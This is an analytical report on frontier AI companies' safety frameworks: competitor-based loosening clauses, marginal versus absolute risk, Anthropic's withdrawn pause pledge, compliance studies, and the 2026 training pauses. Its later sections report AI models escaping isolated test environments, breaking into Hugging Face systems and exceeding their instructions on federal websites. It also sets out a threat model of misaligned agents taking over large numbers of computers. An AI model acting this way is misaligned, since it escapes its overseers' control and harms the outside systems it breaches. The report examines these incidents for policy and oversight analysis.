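OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. It judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and whether a model speeds up its own researchers compared with 2024. A rival's release therefore can't make an OpenAI model count as less capable. OpenAI considers rivals only afterwards, when it decides how much protection a model at that level needs.

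### Misuse

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can pick the least protected one. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon with AI, and every developer's safeguards limit their success rate to 2%. If one firm weakens its safeguards so that the rate on its model rises to 8%, and all 1,000 people switch to that model, successes rise from 20 to 80.

Now suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model that lets 10% succeed. If all 1,000 people use the rival's model, 100 succeed whatever the first firm does, so the first firm adds no harm from these people by lowering its own safeguards.

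The argument weakens if some of the 1,000 don't switch. If 300 stay with the first firm's model, lowering its safeguards raises the number of successes among them from 6 to 24. The firm adds 18 successes instead of 60, so the rival's release cuts the added harm by 70%, the share of people who switched.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which releasing a second unsafe model adds no harm. People with bad intentions must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They question the first two. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of, or may struggle to run an open model on their own hardware. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

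The rival's model must also be as capable as the firm's own and remain available. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The marginal argument is therefore strongest when the rival's model is open, well known and at least as capable as the firm's own.

The argument is stronger still for protection against theft. A thief has little reason to steal a model's files if an equally good model is free to download. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed lower security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Similarly, according to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them, but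 it leaves unclear whether they may do so for other safeguards, such as filters. One of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the ambiguity is probably in the text rather than in their reading of it.

Some attackers evidently do use a careful company's products when others are available, as the example with 300 people assumes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models except in one case of copying a model's abilities. But Anthropic can't see how many attackers went elsewhere, and it selected these cases because they were notable, so the report is little help in estimating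 what share stay.

Accidents are different because the people harmed weren't looking for a dangerous model. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A rival's poor safeguards don't protect the firm's own customers, so lowering safeguards against such accidents does about as much harm as it would have done before the rival's release. Most of these harms fall below the level that OpenAI's framework covers, but the same reasoning applies to some harms that it does cover.

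### Loss of control

Each developer's AI system can escape control separately, so the total risk of escape is close to the sum of the risks from each system. This differs from misuse, where an attacker can choose between models.

Suppose three developers have independent chances a, b and c of causing a catastrophe in this way. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). One developer is considering lowering its safeguards, which would raise its chance from 2% to 8%. The table compares the effect when both rivals are careful and when one has lapsed. The figures are invented, and each column is rounded separately.

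| Rivals' chances | Total if the firm stays at 2% | Total if the firm goes to 8% | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 5.9% | 11.6% | 5.8 points |
| 2% and 10% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 5.3 points |

The rival's lapse more than doubles the total risk, but it reduces the firm's added harm by only about 8%. The firm's extra failures still make a difference unless someone else causes the catastrophe anyway, which remains fairly unlikely. For the lapse to halve the added harm, the rival's own chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be 51%.

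The firm's decision can still look better than it is if the firm measures the increase as a percentage. After the lapse, the same step raises the total by 39% instead of nearly doubling it.

The assumption of independence matters a good deal because developers train their models in similar ways, and one hidden flaw could affect several of them at once. In the extreme case, the firm's system would fail only when the careless rival's system also failed. The total risk would then stay at 11.8%, the combined risk from the two rivals, whether the firm's own risk was 2% or 8%, and the marginal argument would be entirely right. The truth is presumably somewhere between full independence and this extreme. But a firm that weakens its own monitoring or security mostly adds ways for its own system to fail, and there is no obvious reason why these failures should occur only when a rival's system is failing.

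The combined risk could also be greater than the sum of the separate risks. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, or even exchange code and strategies, and so be harder to control than any one of them. If so, the rival's unsafe release would make the firm's own safeguards more valuable.

OpenAI's loosening clause covers all three of its tracked areas, including AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's main concern is keeping human control of systems that improve very quickly. The clause requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should prevent nearly any loosening for self-improvement but might permit a good deal in biology. OpenAI could have stated this difference in the clause or left self-improvement out of it.

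### Judging a rival's model and safeguards

Even for misuse, a firm has to know that the rival's model is dangerous and has worse safeguards than its own. Developers find it hard to establish whether even their own models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before determining whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a firm would have to rely partly on the rival's published test results, which may be based on different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, which helps, but a firm that wants to loosen its safeguards can't count on its rival's cooperation.

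Safeguards are harder to judge because many are invisible from outside. A tester can find out whether a model refuses a request, but not whether staff are watching for suspicious accounts. Williams and colleagues point out that errors are likely to favour loosening, because companies tend to overrate their own protections and underrate other companies'.

A company can be badly wrong about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For almost a year, conversations with people hired to give feedback on its models bypassed its biological weapons filters because a flag marked the traffic as internal. The failure involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic did not know about the gap during that time, and a rival comparing itself with Anthropic would not have known either.

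### How the two companies treat the total

OpenAI argues in its clause that a rival's unguarded system could "significantly increase the baseline risk" of severe harm and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. A higher baseline often does limit what safeguards can do about misuse, because attackers move to the rival's model, but it mostly doesn't limit what they can do about loss of control. In the three-developer example, the background risk rises a lot, but the firm's safeguards still prevent 5.3 points of risk, down from 5.8.

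OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs baseline risk, among other factors, when it reviews a model's safeguards. The framework doesn't specify how baseline risk should affect the decision. A dangerous rival could be a reason to require less of OpenAI's model, because the safeguards on that model achieve less, or to require more, because the world can bear less additional risk. The wording of the clause suggests that OpenAI intends the first.

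OpenAI's framework does not require it to publish an estimate of the absolute risk alongside such a comparison. Anthropic's policy does require something similar. Its risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Mowshowitz reads this candour as the key aim of the reports. The duty prevents Anthropic from reporting only the risk its model adds, but it does not protect against an honest mistake, because it depends on what Anthropic itself believes.

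The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" implies that Anthropic's conduct doesn't affect the other systems. But Anthropic concedes in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that its powerful models may help other developers build similar ones sooner, without comparable safeguards. Competitors can train their models on Claude's answers, learn from studying it, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that such models sell. If a rival's dangerous model exists partly because of Anthropic's, a comparison that takes the rival's model as given leaves out some of the harm Anthropic has caused. Anthropic calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk, and says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI development increases risk overall.

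### Marginal risk in Anthropic's risk reports

The February report gives both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk in the usual way but, more unusually, defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

This test is demanding because a company can't pass it by showing that it contributes only a small share of the total risk. If the firm in the example goes to 8%, it adds 5.3 percentage points of marginal risk. If all three developers were at 8%, the firm would have to report the total, 22.1%, as absolute risk.

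Anthropic gave absolute and marginal risk the same rating in each of its two categories of chemical and biological weapons, so the comparison with rivals did not change the result. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low with substantial uncertainty. A company that was using its competitors' carelessness to make its own risk look smaller would have reported a marginal risk below the absolute one.

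Competitors mattered more in Anthropic's assessment of the benefits. Anthropic justified continuing to develop AI partly by what it can do as a leading company, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and it counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. It expects these benefits to become more important to its case if the risks from its models rise. Anthropic has not yet argued that its models are acceptable because others are worse, at least for these weapons, but its reasoning could support a related argument that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier.

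Mowshowitz writes that the August report also covers both absolute and marginal risk, which he welcomes. The report raised the rating for risks from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz was inclined to call that risk medium. The report's section on biological and chemical weapons retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz summed up part of Anthropic's case as "You should see the other guy", and thought the company could not be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test.

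These ratings determine whether Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors. It doesn't have to as long as it rates the industry-wide risk as low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim in the February report that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR, which also received unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. This is a weaker criticism than saying the risk was high. In its August report, Anthropic said it was less sure than before of its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A duty to state absolute risk is less useful if the company can't measure that risk.

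### Who answers for the total

If each firm considers only the risk it adds, no firm is responsible for the total. Suppose both careful developers in the example respond to the third's lapse by letting their own risk rise from 2% to 8%. The first to do so raises the total risk from 13.6% to 18.9%, and the second raises it to 23.8%. Both are still safer than the third, at 10%, and each can say that most of the risk comes from others.

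Meta's February 2025 framework took this reasoning furthest. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies released models that could each bring about the same disaster, neither model would reach the threshold, because the other could still cause it.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they caused together.

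Someone responsible for the total risk would tighten a firm's limits after a rival's lapse, whereas an escape clause loosens them. Suppose society would accept a 15% chance of catastrophe from the three developers combined. If each rival posed a 2% risk, the firm could pose up to 11.5%. If one rival's risk rose to 10%, the firm would have to stay below 3.7%.

The best reply is that no single firm can control the total risk. With two rivals posing independent risks of 2% and 10%, the total is 11.8% even if the firm shuts down. Anthropic adds that a careful company's departure could raise this figure, and it thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern every frontier developer. Only such bodies could be responsible for the total. This reasonably answers the charge that marginal reasoning is merely an excuse.

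But this argument is a better defence of staying in the race than of lowering safeguards. A firm that stays in with a 2% risk of its own raises the total risk from 11.8% to 13.6%. To offset that, its research and example would have to bring its rivals' combined risk down from 11.8% to 10%. A firm that stays in with an 8% risk would have to bring it down to about 4%. Anthropic's February report lists many benefits of the company being at the frontier, but it doesn't estimate how much they reduce the risk from anyone else.

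## How promises and clauses fared from 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. From then through June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that it was using a loosening clause. The best-known promise to fail in those years was Anthropic's pledge to pause, which had almost no conditions.

### No announced use of a loosening clause

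OpenAI has had its loosening clause since April 2025. Anthropic had one in version 2 of its policy, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, if Anthropic used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Either company would have had to make a public statement if it used its clause, so the lack of an announcement probably means neither formally did.

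The best candidate for a trigger was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, notes that xAI released it without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

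OpenAI did not lower its safeguards in response. About a week after Grok 4 came out, it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High capability in biology and chemistry, with the safeguards its framework requires at that level. Anthropic had strengthened its protections in the same area two months before Grok 4, and in February 2026 it still planned to maintain them.

Grok 4 may not have met OpenAI's conditions anyway, since exceeding a threshold in xAI's draft doesn't establish that the model was High or Critical on OpenAI's scale. Without a model card, OpenAI would also have had little evidence to "rigorously confirm" that xAI's safeguards were worse than its own. Rivals will have the same problem with any developer that publishes nothing, however careless that looks.

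In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses alone, "has not yet arisen", and it kept the sentence in version 3.4 that July. Anthropic had not paused, so no rival could have overtaken it during a pause. The statement therefore does not imply that all its rivals had good safeguards.

Nobody announced using a clause, but that is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI's clause was only 14 months old at the end of June 2026, and OpenAI had shown no public sign of finding its safeguards burdensome enough to want to drop them. Defenders therefore can't show that it resisted much temptation. Critics expected OpenAI to use the clause eventually but gave no date, and it could have loosened its safeguards without announcing it.

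A company can also rewrite its framework instead of invoking an exception. Anthropic had a clause that allowed it to loosen its commitments for 16 months, then replaced the whole policy. This spared it from having to show that a particular rival was reckless or declare that its own models had become part of a serious danger. If rewriting is easier than invoking a clause, companies may seldom invoke one, even under heavy pressure.

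### How Anthropic made its pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they would require. Anthropic put its models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 in some detail. Security at ASL-3 should make hackers without state backing unlikely to steal the model and allow states to steal it only at significant expense.

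Anthropic committed, in bold type, to pausing development of more capable models or delaying their release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic's policy also measured a model's danger against a baseline that could change, for example if dangerous information became more widely available. But a footnote excluded the effects of other companies' language models from this baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Critics of competitor clauses now make the same argument against Anthropic.

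The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had an emergency exception for cases such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in version 2 was much broader. Any frontier developer without equivalent safeguards could trigger it if its actions posed a serious risk. So Anthropic had made its promise more conditional on rivals' conduct well before the rewrite that drew so much criticism.

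In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic also described its policy as a set of protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting", and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company hoped that other frontier developers would adopt similar policies, but it did not make its own pledge conditional on that.

### How staff and outsiders understood the pledge

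On LessWrong, a commenter complained that the policy didn't make clear under what conditions Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge, and said the commenter evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger defended this answer after the 2026 rewrite, saying he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them.

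The employees who told Habryka that the policy bound them "to the mast" were responding to his earlier grievance that Anthropic had broken a promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them disputed that it had, and they offered the policy as a firmer commitment that he should hold the company to. According to Habryka, some also told him that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not.

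Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong participant, similarly recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier. He says the company later abandoned that position, and the policy became the main reason to trust it. The earlier promise is hard to assess because it was mostly made in private conversations and Anthropic may never have formally adopted it. The pause pledge was published, so it is better evidence of how the company treats its promises.

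Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, says no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" was or what would happen if Anthropic broke one. He says early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". This is partly fair, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the policy would evolve and that updates could correct existing safety levels. But a reader who knew that Anthropic might adjust its safety levels would not necessarily have expected it to remove the pause.

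### What the pledge achieved before Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic kept an important part of the promise by applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky's account of how the old policy drove that work suggests that a largely unconditional promise can influence a company when the safeguards are difficult but feasible.

Anthropic's record on smaller promises was mixed. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short during the policy's first year:

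- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the policy's required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It improved its tracking of compliance, but it also doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. There were sensible reasons for a longer interval, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities. Still, Anthropic was already changing promises it had found hard to keep, and it did not cite competitors as a reason.

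Anthropic only partly kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy added capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards. But the safeguards for later levels were still mostly blank when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

### The withdrawal

Thomas says early discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still presented the policy as a public commitment. Staff could read drafts close to the final text of version 3 for at least three months before publication. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently" before the announcement on 24 February 2026.

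For about a year, outsiders were relying on a pledge that people at Anthropic were discussing replacing. Companies can't announce every idea that staff discuss, and the board might have rejected this one. But Anthropic could have said earlier that it was reconsidering the pledge, to give people more time to object or change their own plans.

TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. But Sam Bowman, who also works at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would look like by 2026.

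The withdrawal supports the defenders' claim that firms tend not to keep promises like this one. Anthropic was founded by people unusually worried about AI, many of its staff believed in the pledge, and it had staked its reputation on the policy. If Anthropic would not keep a promise to pause, there is little reason to expect a less worried company to do so.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause, because it expected the later requirements to be impractical. The case therefore does not show that racing pressure makes such promises impossible to keep. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused, or for how long, if it had kept the pledge until a model crossed one of the higher thresholds.

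The critics are right that Anthropic dropped the commitment when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. The loosening clause is less clearly to blame, because Anthropic never invoked it and could have replaced a policy without the clause just as easily. If the clause did any damage, it was probably by making conditional restraint seem normal inside the company, but there is little public evidence about that.

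### Missing and late safety reports

Developers have also failed to keep promises to report on their models' safety. Such a report takes much less effort than a pause, although preparing one can delay a launch.

In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI reviewed its record in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It wrote that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems" (system cards are its equivalent of model cards) and listed six published since it signed its commitments to the White House in 2023. The card for GPT-4o was dated August 2024, although OpenAI had launched that model in May.

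OpenAI also promised to publish a system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, before giving more people access. It kept the promise as worded by publishing the card later that month, though the first subscribers had already been using the tool without a system card.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. This may not have broken the promise, which covered only "frontier" systems. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, so it can determine when the promise applies regardless of what competitors do. xAI's failure to publish a card with Grok 4 is a clearer breach because xAI had promised to share the results.

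Competitor clauses have little to do with these cases. OpenAI did not cite a less careful rival to justify the missing system card for GPT-4.1. That case suggests that removing competitor clauses would leave other exceptions in place, including some that are harder to notice.

### Changes close to a release

Critics suspect that companies weaken their frameworks when those frameworks are about to restrict a new model. Companies made four changes close enough in time to a release to raise this question.

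| Developer and date | What changed | Nearby release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | It dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk and added its loosening clause | o3, one day later |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | It excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| xAI, August 2025 | It removed specific capability thresholds and made several commitments discretionary | Grok 4, the previous month |
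| Anthropic, 26 May 2026 | It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | General release of Mythos-class models, the following month |

OpenAI probably did not need the change to release o3, although the date looks bad. It judged o3 to be below High in all three areas it tracks, so the old ceiling would probably not have stopped the release. OpenAI had told governments about that ceiling only two months earlier, in its February update. The update also listed persuasion among the risks its framework tracked, and the April version of the framework dropped it.

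Anthropic's May 2025 change to its ASL-3 standard fits the critics' suspicion best. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic, the amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it was about to apply the standard for the first time, so a narrower one was useful to it. Anthropic has not said whether its security would have met the older wording, so outsiders can't tell whether the change removed a requirement it was about to fail.

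xAI weakened its framework after the release, which also fits the critics' view that companies adjust their promises to suit their models. The SaferAI researchers found that xAI had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and had changed "would" to "may" in many places. In February 2025 it had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They had the same complaint about Google DeepMind, which had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress and then replaced it with the vaguer idea of substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

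Anthropic's 2026 revision is harder to classify. In version 3.0, a model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. By version 3.4, it had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to making such weapons. The new threshold demands more capability from the model, but it also covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, while the earlier text referred to far greater damage. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more accurately. It also had less reason than before to avoid crossing the threshold, because doing so no longer obliges the company to pause.

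Anthropic made other changes that spring in the opposite direction. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the people who review Anthropic's risk reports, and required regular briefings for the trust. In April the company also recorded that it had met two of its February goals: launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Meeting these goals slightly supports the defenders' prediction that companies will keep promises they have chosen as achievable, though neither goal required Anthropic to delay a model.

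### Compliance with the White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, including testing models for dangers, securing their files and reporting publicly on their limits.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators. A company received a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

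The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed most recently, had the lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their model files. The average for that commitment was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that figure.)

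The scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company that did the work but published nothing received no point, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of the companies also largely don't develop their own models. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

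These commitments had no exception for careless rivals, so the study gives a rough picture of how companies treat unilateral commitments when nobody checks on them. They often do what is easy or good for business, and outsiders can't tell whether they do much of the rest. This partly supports defenders of escape clauses, because removing conditions from a promise evidently doesn't ensure that companies keep it. But many of the indicators would have taken little effort to meet, so racing pressure can't explain all of the poor scores. Adding conditions to make promises more realistic would not help when a company neglects its promises.

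### Compliance with the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the strongest part of the agreement, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model "at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds. That passage has no exception for competitors' behavior, but each company sets its own thresholds and could take competitors into account when doing so.

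The same paper reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese ones. The SaferAI researchers name 12 that had and only six that had not, leaving two unaccounted for. On either count, a substantial minority had failed to publish a framework, which mostly requires writing a document. Neither count measures whether any company has kept the more demanding promise to stop.

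### Scores for the frameworks themselves

SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, before the company dropped the pause pledge. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

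The study scores companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company that ignored an ambitious framework would outscore one with strong practices and a vague framework. It also scores discretionary wording such as "we may consider" lower than a firm commitment. That is reasonable for judging how much a company has promised, but the scores can't show whether companies keep firm promises more often than flexible ones.

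### No direct comparison of the two kinds of promise

None of these studies compares promises with competitor clauses to promises without them, and no other study appears to have done so, although that comparison would bear most directly on the dispute.

The published figures allow a crude comparison. The six companies that, according to Williams and colleagues, judge risk relative to competitors averaged 24% in SaferAI's study, while the other six averaged 14%. The same six (counting Google for Google DeepMind) also had the six highest scores for compliance with the White House commitments, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

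This difference should not be attributed to competitor clauses. These six are mostly large companies at or near the frontier, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The White House scores also cover conduct up to the end of 2024, before OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the frameworks in question. At most, the figures are evidence against the idea that only companies with little interest in safety want such clauses.

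The White House commitments offer only a limited comparison. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, while the eight that signed in September made promises about models more powerful than their own best. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. However, the July version referred to how capable other companies' models were, not how safely those companies behaved, and the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the July signatories' business practices better.

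A useful study would compare similar promises with and without competitor clauses over a period when keeping them hurt the companies that made them. By mid-2026 few such periods had occurred, and only a handful of companies had promised anything that would require them to stop.

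## Who slowed down, and on what conditions, from July to December 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their most advanced work without any agreement that the other would do the same. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a developer will restrain itself when its rivals have promised nothing. It is a rough test, because both companies chose when to slow down and are the main sources on what they lost by doing so.

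The table lists what the two companies did and what their leaders offered to do if others joined in. Each date is when the action or offer was announced or first reported.

| Date | Step or offer | Duration | Stated reason | Stated cost | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Astra was out by 11 September | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | A later release | No |
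| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a pause in one stage of training | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Safeguards had to catch up with the models | "Great cost and delays", no figure | No |
| 11 September | Altman is open to slowing down | Unspecified | Concern about more capable systems | None yet | Yes, on other leading labs |
| September | Amodei gives outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic | Ongoing | Outsiders can check safety practices | No figure | No |
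| September | Amodei proposes limits on the rate of progress | Unspecified | Safety work needs time to keep up | None yet | Yes, on other companies and governments |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Up to about four weeks | It needed additional safeguards | "A real competitive cost", no figure | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Six weeks in a race where leads are a few months | No |
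| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Safeguards must keep pace | No figure | No |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Unspecified | People must stay in control | None yet | Yes, on all frontier labs |

Everything the companies actually did was unconditional, at least as they announced it. Every proposal for a broader slowdown depended on someone else.

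### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during testing and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could restart.

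OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was doing smaller runs first to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any of its AI development over safety concerns until then.

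OpenAI gave no figure for the delays, but it estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This extra computing will still be needed after the pause ends, so it may eventually matter more than the two lost weeks.

OpenAI's safety framework only partly explains the two-week pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This is probably the clearest case so far of a safety framework slowing down the company that wrote it. But the pause was over by 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons, and told reporters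 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident.

OpenAI followed its ordinary rule and did not claim that a rival had triggered its loosening clause, so the episode gives little evidence of what it would do after a rival's reckless release. Astra's slowdown was also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on 11 September, already discussed the launch five weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

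The second pause came about two weeks later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI later gave a different trigger for the September pause, saying that an agent had escaped its isolated training environment, though both could have contributed.

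OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The condition for resuming concerned OpenAI's own protections, and OpenAI decided when that condition was met.

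### Anthropic from August to November

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the first pause, in which OpenAI held back part of its training. In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

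Anthropic's chief executive sounded more worried a few weeks later, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He also acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. These statements are hard to reconcile with the company's position in August. He could reply that he was not asking for a pause, since he defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, not as halting training.

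Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

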